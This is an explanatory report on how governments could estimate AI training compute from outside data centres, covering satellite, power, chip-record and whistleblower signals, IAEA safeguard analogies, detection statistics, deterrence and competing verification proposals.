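# How sure can outside monitoring of AI training runs be, and how sure does it need to be?

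## What an outsider can observe of a training run

Outside monitoring of AI training runs means estimating, from outside the data centre, how much computation a developer has used to build an AI model. Governments want to know this because several laws and proposed treaties on AI apply only above a set amount of computation. The stakes are lower for a regulator that only needs to find out which companies owe it a safety report than for a state that needs to know whether a rival has kept their agreement to stop building larger models.

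A current AI model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers (its parameters) that turn an input, such as a question, into an output. During training, computers process a vast number of examples and adjust the parameters slightly at each step. Engineers measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic operation such as an addition. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes large training runs as using hundreds or thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, reserves "large-scale" for runs that use thousands of chips over multiple months. Someone has to buy that many chips, and they need a building, a power supply and a cooling plant. Code and data leave no comparable trace, which is why the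 UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* treats computing power ("compute") as one of the most promising things to verify.

### The compute formula

The compute of a training run is the product of four quantities:

training compute (FLOP) = number of chips × peak speed per chip (FLOP per second) × utilisation × time (seconds)

Peak speed depends on the model of chip. The usual yardstick is Nvidia's H100, which performs up to 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. An "H100-equivalent" is that much capacity on any hardware. Utilisation, the share of peak speed that a workload achieves in practice, stays below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

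At 40% utilisation, one H100 performs roughly 10^21 FLOP in 30 days, so a thousand perform 10^24, ten thousand perform 10^25 and a hundred thousand perform 10^26.

An outsider who cannot learn a site's utilisation can assume it is 100% to get a ceiling on the computation the site could have done. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that advocates a halt to the development of superhuman AI, gives an example in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. By its figures, sixteen H100s would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, which is possible only if every chip runs at peak speed throughout. At 40% utilisation, the same run would take about five years. The ceiling still lets a monitor rule out runs that were too large for a site, even when nobody outside knows what the site did.

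The formula counts the operations that a set of chips performs, while legal thresholds apply to the compute used to train a model. Chips on one site may train several models, or spend months answering users' questions (inference), and a developer can train one model across several sites. It is also unclear which operations count as training. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes counting all computation that contributes directly to updating a model's parameters, then allowing specific exclusions. It also suggests that the EU's wording, "cumulative" computation, would benefit from clarification.

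### The boundary and the signals

Monitoring counts as "outside" when no inspector enters the data centre and nobody installs a monitoring device in it. Outside signals include logs that the developer sends out and a chip's location, if measured from a distance. This definition excludes some of the most powerful ideas in the literature. Shavit's scheme depends on inspectors examining a random sample of chips for stored snapshots of the model in training. Baker and colleagues propose network taps and power sensors next to the chips.

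*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by the cooperation they require. Five need little or none from the suspected state: remote sensing, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. Diplomats call these national technical means, i.e. a state's own satellites, sensors and intelligence. This section also includes the developer's reports and remote chip location, which need the other side's cooperation but don't require it to admit inspectors.

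Each signal informs different terms of the formula.

Imagery and heat mainly help an outsider estimate the number of chips. Nearly all the electricity that chips consume leaves the building as heat, so the size of the cooling plant is a rough guide to how many are inside. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the heat from 10,000 H100-equivalents at about 10 megawatts, enough to require cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Commercial satellites can resolve objects less than a metre across, as Wasil and colleagues note, and infrared sensors may detect heat from a building whose machinery is hidden. A series of images also dates the construction work, which limits how long the chips can have been running, but images can't show how heavily the chips were used.

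Electricity use can also help a monitor estimate the number of chips and, if the monitor can follow consumption from week to week, how long they run. The data may come from a cooperative utility, meters on the public grid or espionage. A training run would be expected to produce a high, flat load for weeks, but such a load is only weak evidence that utilisation is high. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that climate simulation and financial modelling can produce a similar load. How accurately kilowatt-hours can be converted into FLOP is contested.

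A monitor can use chip records, such as sales ledgers, customs declarations and bank transfers, to estimate the number of chips and their peak speed. Wasil and colleagues give the example of a region whose chip imports suddenly far exceed what its declared data centres could need. Overhead images don't show which model of chip is inside a building, so without these records the monitor would have to rely on the developer or an informant for the peak speed. Sales records don't show where the chips went afterwards, but locating them remotely may help. A server sends a query to a chip over the network, and the delay in the reply sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server.

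Reported compute is the only signal that directly gives the left-hand side of the formula, and it is the most practical source for utilisation. Providers in the EU must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the legal threshold, or of reasonably foreseeing that they will reach it. *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists compute estimates and the method of estimation among the required contents of the notification. Erben and colleagues describe two such methods, one based on the hardware, as in the formula above, and the other on the number of parameters and the amount of training data. A monitor who has both estimates can check whether they agree. Cloud companies can also provide data, since they already record chip types and chip-hours (number of chips multiplied by time) to bill their customers. The weakness is that these figures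 come from the party under examination or its supplier, and if a developer owns its data centres, there are no cloud billing records to check its figures against.

Finally, human sources can provide evidence on any term. An employee, a contractor or even a neighbour may know of a site that is on no list, and an employee may also know what model the chips were training, which physical signals cannot show. Whether such a person exists and comes forward is hard to predict. Baker and colleagues say that the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are.

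Several independent signals indicate how many chips a site has, but very few indicate how heavily the chips are used or for what purpose. An outsider can therefore estimate what a site could do better than what it did. This may be why Baker and colleagues list satellite images and open-source information only as "less robust" supplements to their six main layers of verification. Three of the six main layers, however, are whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence, none of which requires anyone to enter a data centre.

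### Declared and undeclared sites

A monitor has two tasks, and success at one is no evidence of success at the other. The first is to check what a declared site does. The owner has told the monitor where the site is and probably how many chips it holds, so the monitor still has to find out how heavily the chips are used, for how long and for what purpose. The second task is to show that any undeclared sites together hold too few chips to matter, and here the monitor starts with none of this information.

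Baker and colleagues make nearly the same distinction, between verifying the declared uses of compute and verifying that there are no undeclared ones. They divide undeclared uses into secret work at known data centres and work at hidden data centres. Secret work at a known site belongs to the first task, because the monitor knows where to look.

The second task is harder, both in logic and in practice. A good photograph can establish that a data centre exists, but no photograph can establish that a country has no others. Developers' reports help little, since the owner of a hidden site does not file any. Koopmanschap and Barten think the search for hidden sites decides whether verification succeeds, because if it fails, the regime covers only the compute that its members choose to show. They add that if the parties track every new chip from the factory onwards, they need to search for hidden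 stock only once, when the agreement begins.

### Three numbers that share a name

Writers on this subject use "threshold" for different kinds of quantities. If a rule bans training runs above 10^25 FLOP, the compute threshold is 10^25, an amount of arithmetic. If monitoring would flag nine of every ten runs that break the rule, its detection probability is 90%, which describes the monitoring system before anything has happened. A minister who receives an alarm must judge how likely it is that this alarm points to a real violation. If she will act only when that probability exceeds, say, 95%, then 95% is her confidence threshold.

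The chance that an alarm is right depends on the system's detection probability, how often it raises false alarms, and how common violations are. A detection probability of 90% therefore does not make an alarm 90% likely to be right.

The compute threshold affects the other two. MIRI notes that 100,000 chips working on a run of 10^26 FLOP are much easier to notice than 1,000 chips working on one of 10^24. Yet proposals tend to specify only the threshold exactly and leave the other two vague. Koopmanschap and Barten, for instance, consider the problem of known sites solved when the regime prevents violations there "with high confidence", but they give no figure for that confidence.

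### Compute thresholds in law and in proposals

The table sets the main compute thresholds beside the number of H100s that would reach each of them in 30 days at 40% utilisation.

| Rule or proposal | Compute threshold | Consequence above it | H100s for a 30-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notification, risk assessment, incident reports | about 10,000 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Transparency and incident-reporting duties | about 100,000 |
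| MIRI's draft agreement | 10^24 FLOP | Prohibition | about 1,000 |
| MIRI's draft agreement | 10^22 FLOP | Approval in advance and monitoring | about 10 |

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose a systemic risk. Ansari's account of April 2026 still gives that figure, but Article 51(3) provides for updates as the technology develops. One argument for raising it is that Erben and colleagues think compute thresholds work best when they pick out the ten to twenty most advanced models, and about 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP by 2025, according to an estimate in MIRI's *Summary* (2026). California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. An earlier US federal reporting rule, in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, lasted until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

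Public authorities currently take developers mostly at their word. Ansari compared the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that all three relied on self-reported compute. None had set up an independent technical way to check that the figures were accurate or that developers had disclosed every relevant run.

MIRI's figures come from a draft treaty between the United States and China, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Besides setting the two thresholds in the table, it would ban further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP and require owners of clusters larger than 16 H100-equivalents to move them into monitored facilities. MIRI's May 2026 summary repeats all of these numbers. Under the draft, the treaty's technical body could revise them, and in an emergency it could do so for up to thirty days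 without the governing council's approval. Some existing models were trained with more compute than the prohibition threshold allows, e.g. DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. MIRI justifies so low a limit by arguing that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model requires, and that the compute needed for any given level of ability has been falling by a factor of about three each year.

Other proposals are far more permissive. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight, four of which give a figure. Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban runs above 10^25 FLOP. Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre would both require a licence from 10^25 FLOP and ban runs only above 10^27. They would also cap processing speed, Miotti and colleagues at 10^19 FLOP per second (roughly 10,000 H100s) and Aguirre at 10^20 (roughly 100,000). A cap on speed is easier for an outsider to check than a cap on total compute, because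 it depends only on the number of chips and their peak speed, the two terms on which outside evidence is strongest.

In the 2026 conference version of MIRI's draft agreement, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose giving inspectors continuing physical access to the chips from the start, rather than policing MIRI's threshold from outside. They say reliable checks on how the chips are used probably require this access. Clusters just above the 16-chip limit are even harder to check because inspectors have to find them first, and MIRI concedes that monitoring at that size is probably not reliable.

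## How a detection standard is calculated

Nuclear inspectors have long had to set numerical standards for detection, and much of the writing on AI verification uses their system as a model. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert material from civilian nuclear plants to weapons. The 2022 edition of its *Safeguards Glossary* defines every part of a detection standard: the size of violation that matters, the probability of detecting it, the false-alarm rate and the detection time.

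### The numbers in nuclear safeguards

The Agency measures the size of a violation in "significant quantities". One significant quantity is roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. The figure is 75 kg of uranium-235 for low-enriched uranium, the usual fuel of nuclear power stations, because some would be lost in the further enrichment it needs. All these figures allow for processing losses, so they differ from critical masses, the smallest amounts that can sustain a chain reaction.

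The time limit depends on how quickly a state could turn diverted material into the metal parts of a bomb. The IAEA calls this the conversion time and estimates it pessimistically, assuming the state has already built the necessary plants, tested the process and made every non-nuclear component. In the 2001 edition of the Glossary, the IAEA wrote that detection time should roughly match conversion time, and it listed goals for detection time in months.

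| Material diverted | Conversion time | Detection goal (2001) |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as pure compounds | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in spent reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

For metal, the one-month goal is much longer than the time a state needs to make weapon components. Inspectors who only just met it could discover the loss about three weeks after the state had finished the components, although the state would still have to assemble the weapon. The Agency also accepted longer goals for states where it had concluded that there was no undeclared material. In the 2022 edition, detection time is the time available to detect a given step towards a weapon. The Agency uses this figure for planning and draws up a separate plan for each state.

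For detection probability, the Agency used two standard levels in 2001, 90% ("high") and 20% ("low"), and by 2022 it had added a medium level of 50%. The level determines how many items inspectors check. If a store holds N items, and a state would have to empty D of them to obtain a significant quantity, the number to check is

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

where β is the chance of missing the diversion that the inspectors will tolerate. Take a store of 100 containers with 2 kg of plutonium in each. A state would have to empty four to obtain 8 kg. Inspectors who want a 20% chance of picking at least one empty container must check 6 of them, a 50% chance takes 16, and a 90% chance takes 44. The real probability is lower if their instruments sometimes fail to recognise a container that someone has tampered with.

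The Agency keeps the false-alarm rate low because inspectors have to investigate every discrepancy. In 2001 it usually set the rate at 5% or less, and the 2022 edition gives 1% as an example.

Significant quantities and conversion times therefore rest on physics and engineering, but the two probabilities, including the 90% figure, are choices about how much inspection to pay for and how much disruption to accept.

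These probabilities also don't measure how likely the Agency is to find a secret plant. Inspectors can only take a random sample from a list, and a state that hides a plant leaves it off the list. The US National Academies' *Nuclear Proliferation and Arms Control Monitoring, Detection, and Verification* (2021) cites Iraq, which was under safeguards but had an undeclared weapons programme that came to light only after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the Agency responded with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access in the states that accept it. Baker, who later led the RAND working paper, reviewed the records of the original and strengthened systems in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). He found that the original system repeatedly missed undeclared facilities, though each programme was discovered or abandoned before it produced a weapon.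 He knew of no major failure of the strengthened system, but that record can't include violations nobody has discovered.

### The AI counterparts

The counterpart of a significant quantity would be the smallest amount of compute that might be enough for a developer to build a dangerous model. There is no agreed figure, and the thresholds for a ban in the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared differ by a factor of a thousand. The figure would also have to be lowered over time. The significant quantity of plutonium was 8 kg in both editions of the Glossary, 21 years apart. But if the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling at the rate MIRI estimates, a threshold that was right when the parties signed would be nine times too high two years later.

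Unlike a hidden 4 kg of plutonium, which stays at 4 kg, a hidden cluster of chips adds to its total compute every day and will pass any threshold if it runs for long enough. A detection standard therefore has to set the size of the violation and the detection time together. At 40% utilisation, 1,000 H100s need about 300 days to reach 10^25 FLOP, 10,000 need 30 days and 100,000 need 3 days. These periods are the nearest AI equivalent to conversion times. The largest clusters are the easiest to see but leave the least time to react, so a monitor would have to notice the site being built, because by the time it noticed the run it would probably be too late.

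Shavit gives a worked example of a standard for AI, though his scheme relies on inspectors. He asks for a 90% chance of catching a prohibited run within 30 days of its end. Evidence from the early part of a run doesn't prove a violation, since the developer might have stopped at the limit, so he guarantees detection only for runs of at least twice the limit. He considers a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a limit of about 10^25 FLOP. Inspectors would have to check roughly 232,000 chips a year. At 1,000 chips each, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The workload is inversely proportional to the limit, so a limit of 10^24 FLOP would require about ten times as many inspectors.

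A 30-day detection deadline is only useful if the other side can still respond by then. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), an economic model of an agreement between two countries to pause AI development, derives the deadline from the time a response would take. In its main example, the weaker country is six months behind and would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the paused leader. The leader must discover the violation and respond within those 12 months, minus the time it needs to restart its own programme. But both countries keep acquiring chips during the pause, and Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. Two years into the pause, the weaker country could catch up in 5.7 months. The inputs are illustrative, not estimates, but the mechanism doesn't depend on their exact values. As long as chip stocks grow, a detection time that was adequate when the agreement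 was signed will become too long.

Detection probability and the false-alarm rate mean the same for AI as for plutonium, but they are harder to establish for AI. Nuclear inspectors can calculate the chance of picking an empty container because they know how many containers there are and choose at random. A satellite analyst looking for a hidden data centre has no list of sites to sample from, and would have to estimate the chance of finding one from trials on known sites, whose owners may not have tried to hide them.

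### Trading detections against false alarms

Most signals are measurements that vary even when nobody is cheating. A monitor might compare the heat leaving a data centre with the heat its declared chips should produce. Readings from compliant sites will sometimes be higher than expected because of weather, old cooling equipment or sensor errors. The monitor has to choose a cut-off above which it raises an alarm. A higher cut-off produces fewer false alarms but misses more violations.

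Suppose the readings from honest sites follow a bell curve, and a violation shifts the reading upwards by 2.93 standard deviations (the usual measure of how widely readings scatter). The monitor can then detect 90% of violations with a 5% false-alarm rate. If it raises the cut-off for an alarm to reduce that rate to 1%, detection falls to 73%, and at 0.1% it falls to 43%. A claim that a method "detects 90% of violations" therefore means little unless it also gives the false-alarm rate.

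The monitor can avoid this trade-off only by looking for larger violations or measuring more accurately. For 90% detection with 1% false alarms, the violation must be about 3.6 times the standard deviation of the measurement error. To detect the loss of 8 kg of plutonium at that standard, the IAEA would need to measure a plant's stock with a standard deviation of no more than about 2.2 kg. The error may be greater in a large plant with poor measurements, and the IAEA warns that a state could hide a diversion within that error. Attempts to count a country's chips face the same problem.

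Repeated measurement helps with random errors, which tend to cancel out over many readings, but not with systematic errors, which are the same each time. If an analyst has overestimated how much heat each chip gives off, they will underestimate the number of chips on every satellite pass.

### How often an alarm is right

Even a good signal produces mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose a monitor watches 1,000 candidate sites, 2 of which are in violation, using a signal that flags 90% of violating sites and 5% of innocent ones. On average, it will flag 1.8 violating sites and 49.9 innocent ones, so a flagged site has about a 3.5% chance of being in violation (1.8 out of 51.7).

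Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

odds after the alarm = odds before the alarm × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the detection probability divided by the false-alarm rate, here 90/5 = 18. Before the alarm, the odds that a given site was in violation were 2 to 998, or 1 to 499. After the alarm, they are 18 to 499, a probability of 3.5%. A violation is now about 17 times as probable as before, but still very unlikely.

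A thousand sites is a realistic number for large data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide have a capacity above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. The estimate for sites above 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100s, is 10,000 to 30,000. If 2 violations were hidden among 20,000 sites, an alarm from the same signal would be right about 0.2% of the time. The 20,000 figure also leaves out buildings not listed as data centres, and there are millions of commercial electricity customers of that size.

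The number of violations is much less certain than the number of sites. A monitor can't know that exactly 2 sites in 1,000 are violations, so it has to estimate that figure by judging the other side's intentions. Two analysts with the same photographs can disagree about what an alarm means because they started with different views of the government concerned. If an agreement deters cheating, violations become rarer and a larger share of alarms will be false.

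The standard also depends on whether the monitor is judging a site or a country. If the monitor accused a country with 1,000 sites whenever any one of them set off an alarm, a 5% false-alarm rate per site would make a false accusation practically certain. To keep the chance of falsely accusing an honest country to 5%, the rate per site would have to be about 0.005%, assuming that errors at different sites are unrelated.

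### Combining signals

A monitor can seek confirmation from a second signal. If it is as good as the first and independent of it, its likelihood ratio is also 18, and the two ratios multiply to 324. The odds rise from 1 to 499 to 324 to 499, a probability of about 39%. A third such signal raises the probability to about 92%.

The rule that gives this confidence also misses more violations, because a real violation now has to set off every signal. The table shows the results of several rules for the same 1,000 sites.

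| Sites the monitor flags | Violations flagged (of 2) | Innocent sites flagged (of 998) | Chance that a flagged site is a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal only | 1.80 | 49.9 | 3.5% |
| Both of two signals | 1.62 | 2.5 | 39% |
| All of three signals | 1.46 | 0.1 | 92% |
| At least two of three | 1.94 | 7.2 | 21% |
| Any of three | 2.00 | 142.3 | 1.4% |

If the monitor demands all three signals, it catches 73% of violations instead of 90%. If it accepts any two, it catches 97%, but about four in five of the flagged sites are innocent. The better rule depends on what the monitor does with the flagged sites. A list of nine sites with about two violators is good enough if the monitor can follow up with more satellite time or questions to the government, but poor if the next step is sanctions.

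The figures of 39% and 92% hold only if the signals are independent, meaning that an innocent site that sets off one is no more likely than other innocent sites to set off another. Physical signals are often not independent. A cryptocurrency mine uses a great deal of electricity, gives off a great deal of heat and has large cooling units on the roof, so the same innocent activity may set off electricity, infrared and imagery alarms.

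Suppose that half of the innocent sites that set off the first signal also set off the second, instead of the 5% expected if the signals were independent. About 25 innocent sites then set off both signals, instead of 2.5, and the chance that a site with two alarms is a violation falls from 39% to 6%. If a third signal overlaps with the others to the same degree, the chance after three alarms is about 10%, not 92%. Even if only 10% of the innocent sites that set off the first signal also set off the second, the chance after two alarms falls to about 25%.

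Signals can also miss the same violations. If one violator in ten hides its chips where no physical sensor can detect them, the monitor can detect at most 90% of violations by physical means, however many sensors it adds. Shrinking a site weakens several signals at once. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a site with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre container, has no noticeable cooling equipment outside, and uses as much electricity as an ordinary business.

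A monitor therefore gains most from sources that go wrong for different reasons. Baker and colleagues suggest that whistleblower programmes and checks on the chain of custody of chips could still work if a developer split its work among fairly small clusters. Whether an employee talks or a serial number is missing depends little on a building's size or heat. The IAEA combines its evidence in a similar way. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how its analysts compare what a state declares, what inspectors find and outside information such as news reports, trade data and information from other governments. These sources are not always independent. If a newspaper report and a foreign government's tip both come from one informant, they should count as one signal.

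### Detection over time

A hidden site that escapes notice in one month may be found in the next. If the chance of detection each month is p, and the months are independent, the chance of detection within n months is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 5%, the chance of detection is 46% after a year and 90% after about 45 months. That is far too slow if the violation is a three-month training run, because the chance of detecting it in that time is only 14%.

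The same formula also gives the monthly chance of detection needed to meet a deadline. A monitor needs about a 17% chance each month to reach 90% within a year, and 54% to reach it within three months. If the catch-up times in Gan's example serve as deadlines, the deadline shrinks from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.7 months two years later, and the required monthly chance rises from 17% to 33%. Monitoring that only just met the standard at the start would therefore have to improve to keep meeting it.

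False alarms accumulate as well. A 1% monthly rate gives each innocent site an 11% chance of at least one alarm over a year, so a monitor of 1,000 sites would have to clear more than a hundred of them. The figures for detection and false alarms should therefore refer to the same period. Quoting 90% detection per year alongside 1% false alarms per image makes a method look much better than it is.

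Independence between months is also a doubtful assumption, and it usually makes the estimated chance of detection too high. If analysts overlooked a building in January because it looks like a warehouse, they are likely to overlook it in February for the same reason. Suppose that half of all hidden sites have a 10% chance of discovery each month and the other half have none. The average in the first month is 5%, as before, but the chance of detection after a year is 36%, not 46%. It will never exceed 50%, because more time doesn't help with sites the method can't find.

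The chance of detection also depends on how long the evidence lasts. A building may stand for decades, so a satellite that misses it this month can photograph it later. The electrical load of a training run ends with the run, so a monitor that misses it can check it later only if somebody has kept the meter readings. The 2022 Glossary likewise says that inspectors' chance of catching an event depends on how often they look and how long its traces remain.

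### When cheating does not pay

A monitor may not need to catch every violator if the risk of discovery is enough to put them off. How high must that risk be? Let G be what a government or company gains, compared with complying, if it cheats and nobody finds out. Let L be what it loses, again compared with complying, if the monitor catches it. With a detection probability of p, the expected value of cheating is

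(1 − p) × G − p × L

This is negative, so that cheating does not pay, when

p > G / (G + L)

To deter a violation, the monitor needs a detection probability above 50% if the possible loss equals the gain, above 10% if the loss is nine times the gain, and above 90% if the loss is a ninth of the gain. By the same calculation, of the IAEA's three standard detection levels, 90% deters if the loss is more than a ninth of the gain, 50% if it is more than the gain, and 20% if it is more than four times the gain. In theory, heavier penalties can therefore make up for weaker monitoring.

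The formula assumes that both sides know G and L. A regulator can estimate them reasonably well for a company that wants to avoid the cost of a safety report. For a state that hopes to gain a decisive lead in AI, the estimate is guesswork, and the required chance of detection is sensitive to it. A monitor that believes the loss is nine times the gain will aim for a chance of detection just over 10%. If the gain is ten times larger than it thinks, it needs 53%. The gain may also depend on the monitoring itself. Baker argues that under weak monitoring each state has more reason to cheat, partly because it fears that the other is already doing so. Better monitoring would then raise p and reduce G. His argument depends on states being able to tell when monitoring is weak, and on their either having a standing temptation to cheat or trusting each other very little.

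Deterrence also requires that a state caught cheating lose the gain or face a penalty that outweighs it. A state that has finished training a model can copy it and keep it. Its net loss if caught is then the penalty minus the gain, and the formula becomes p > G / penalty. A penalty twice the gain requires a detection probability above 50%, and if the penalty is smaller than the gain, even certain detection will not deter. A monitor that discovers the run halfway through may be able to deny the state the model as well as punish it, so the standard should include detection time as well as detection probability.

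Another assumption is that punishment always follows detection. If there is only a probability q that it does, and an unpunished cheater keeps its gain, the condition is

p × q > G / (G + L)

When gain and loss are equal and governments punish half of the violations they detect, even perfect detection only makes a cheater indifferent between cheating and complying. A government may hold back because a response would hurt its own interests or because its allies object. It may also doubt the alarm if the base rate of violations is low, since few governments would impose sanctions on evidence that is right 3.5% of the time. If governments require all three signals from the earlier example before they act, a violation has a 73% chance of meeting that standard, compared with a 90% chance of triggering any given signal.

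Punishing the innocent weakens deterrence too, because it makes compliance less attractive. If a party that complies has a probability f of suffering the loss L, the detection probability must exceed (G + f × L) / (G + L). If the gain and loss are equal, a 5% chance of wrongful punishment raises the requirement only from 50% to 52.5%. But if 5% is the monthly false-alarm rate and every alarm leads to punishment, f is 46% over a year, and the required detection probability rises to 73%.

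Monitoring also has a cost, which limits how much deterrence an agreement can provide in Gan's model, because neither country will spend more on monitoring than it gains from the agreement. In his main example, the two countries can sustain cooperation for about 19 months. After that, the monitoring required to deter a secret advance costs more than the agreement is worth to them. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the period to about 32 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the first day. Deterrence is harder between similar countries. If the weaker one has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind, deterrence takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

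Finally, a potential cheater acts on its own estimate of the odds of detection. If the true probability is 60% but a leader believes it is 20%, the threat of detection will deter that leader only as much as a 20% chance would. The IAEA expects deterrence to increase with its ability to detect violations, but calls the level of deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable". Baker assumes that experts would examine an important monitoring system closely enough for its weaknesses to become known. That is plausible for inspections under a published treaty, but less so for spy satellites and informants. Governments keep the capabilities of those sources secret to prevent evasion, so a potential cheater may underestimate them.

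## Three views on what outside monitoring can establish

The calculations in the previous section need a detection probability, which for hidden AI training runs is still a matter of judgement. People who have worked on the problem hold broadly three views. Some think a violation large enough to matter would be too large to hide, so satellites and intelligence agencies can support an agreement. Others think outside signals can show a monitor where to look but can't give assurance, which has to come from tracking chips and from inspectors or equipment inside data centres. Still others think the required confidence is a matter for political bargaining, because measures that make one government surer tend to expose the other's secrets.

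### Too big to hide

The AI Futures Project, a team of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, makes the optimistic case in *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026), a scenario it offers as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI down, and superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the two governments don't trust each other, so each must be better off inside the agreement even if it expects the other to cheat as hard as it can.

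The two governments first take joint control of the supply of new chips. Alexander thinks this is easy, since only a few companies can design AI chips and only a few factories can make them. The governments then look for the chips that already exist. Most are in data centres the size of small cities, which use as much electricity as whole power plants produce. The governments find the rest through sales records from companies such as Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC. Finally, both countries move their chips to licensed sites, where the other side's auditors can check what the chips are doing.

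Kokotajlo's team estimates that about 1.5% of existing chips would escape detection, but that a government would need more than a decade to turn them into a decisive advantage. By then the agreement should have served its purpose. The team's optimism therefore depends largely on a generous detection standard, under which only large violations matter and the monitor has years to find them.

Earlier arms treaties offer precedents for relying on what each side can see for itself. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, mention the naval treaties of the early twentieth century and some of the nuclear treaties of the Cold War. Panda and McKeon (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, add the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, whose monitoring network works entirely at a distance. Unlike a battleship, though, a training run may still work when divided among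 twenty data centres, which could make it harder to detect.

Large AI sites are visible today. The research group Epoch AI estimates the power, computing capacity and cost of the world's largest AI data centres from satellite images, permits and its knowledge of how companies build them. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a Federation of American Scientists study that draws on Epoch's project, recommends satellite imagery as only one of several methods for monitoring AI agreements. Both projects show that outsiders can measure big sites whose owners have applied for permits and made little effort to hide them. They are weaker evidence that outsiders could measure a site that a government is trying to conceal.

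Plan A's supporters also accept that outside monitoring has limits. They use outside evidence to find chips, not to learn what the chips are doing. To learn that, they would send in auditors with monitoring equipment that Alexander says would take one or two years to develop.

The second limit is time, because a dangerous model will need less hardware as chips and algorithms improve. Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that once a university's computers are enough to train one, agreements between governments that don't trust each other become impossible, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered machines. He thinks this is decades away.

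Readers of the AI Futures Project's announcement disagreed about how soon modest hardware might be enough to produce superhuman AI. One argued that researchers would probably discover a sufficiently efficient algorithm. Another thought small laboratories were unlikely to find one, because about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale computing. The answer matters a great deal for a hidden project with 1.5% of the country's compute. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given ability was falling by a factor of about three each year. If that rate continued and the project had access to the new methods, then in just under four years it could match what the country's entire stock could do at the start. The estimate of more than a decade therefore probably depends on Plan A's measures to slow algorithmic progress.

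### Assurance from chips and from inside data centres

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, agree that 100,000 H100s in one place would probably be detectable. But they argue that a government breaking an agreement would have every reason to spread the chips out. It could put 5,000 at each of twenty sites and train a single model across all of them.

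Each site would need about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and hundreds of existing data centres have more capacity than that. A government could choose air-cooled chips to avoid the more distinctive equipment that liquid cooling requires. Chips also perform about 1.6 times as many operations per watt each year, and at that rate the same amount of computing would need about 2.3 megawatts two years later.

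Splitting a run makes it less efficient, since the sites have to exchange data over slower connections. Scher and Thiergart think a state would gladly accept a 30% penalty. A run that takes 30 days in one building would then take 39 days across the twenty sites.

Their evidence that such a run is possible was suggestive rather than conclusive. Google had trained its Gemini models across several data centres, but over its own fast network and with no need for secrecy. Researchers had shown how to train with much less communication between sites, but only on a small scale. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that a run can be split with little loss of efficiency, because they want to find verification methods that would work even under pessimistic conditions. Neither paper therefore shows that a government could carry out a large, secret, distributed run, but a monitor that relied on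 spotting giant buildings would have to assume that no government could.

Scher and Thiergart would rather track AI chips than search for data centres. Fewer than twenty factories make advanced AI chips, so it is easier to monitor where the chips are made than everywhere they might go. More than 80% of the electricity used by data centres goes to work other than AI, so a search for data centres would mostly find buildings that aren't used for AI. Rules covering every site above, say, 5 megawatts would also cover classified government networks. Inspectors would have to ask whether those sites contained AI chips, and Scher and Thiergart suggest that tracking the chips from the start might be easier.

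Scher and Thiergart would locate each chip once, through declarations and inspections or by monitoring the factory, and then track it. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately. Remote tracking needs better security, because each chip proves its identity with a secret digital key, and anyone who extracts the key can make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart would also monitor data centre construction, and they think focusing on data centres may be enough for domestic regulation, where the other party is less determined to cheat.

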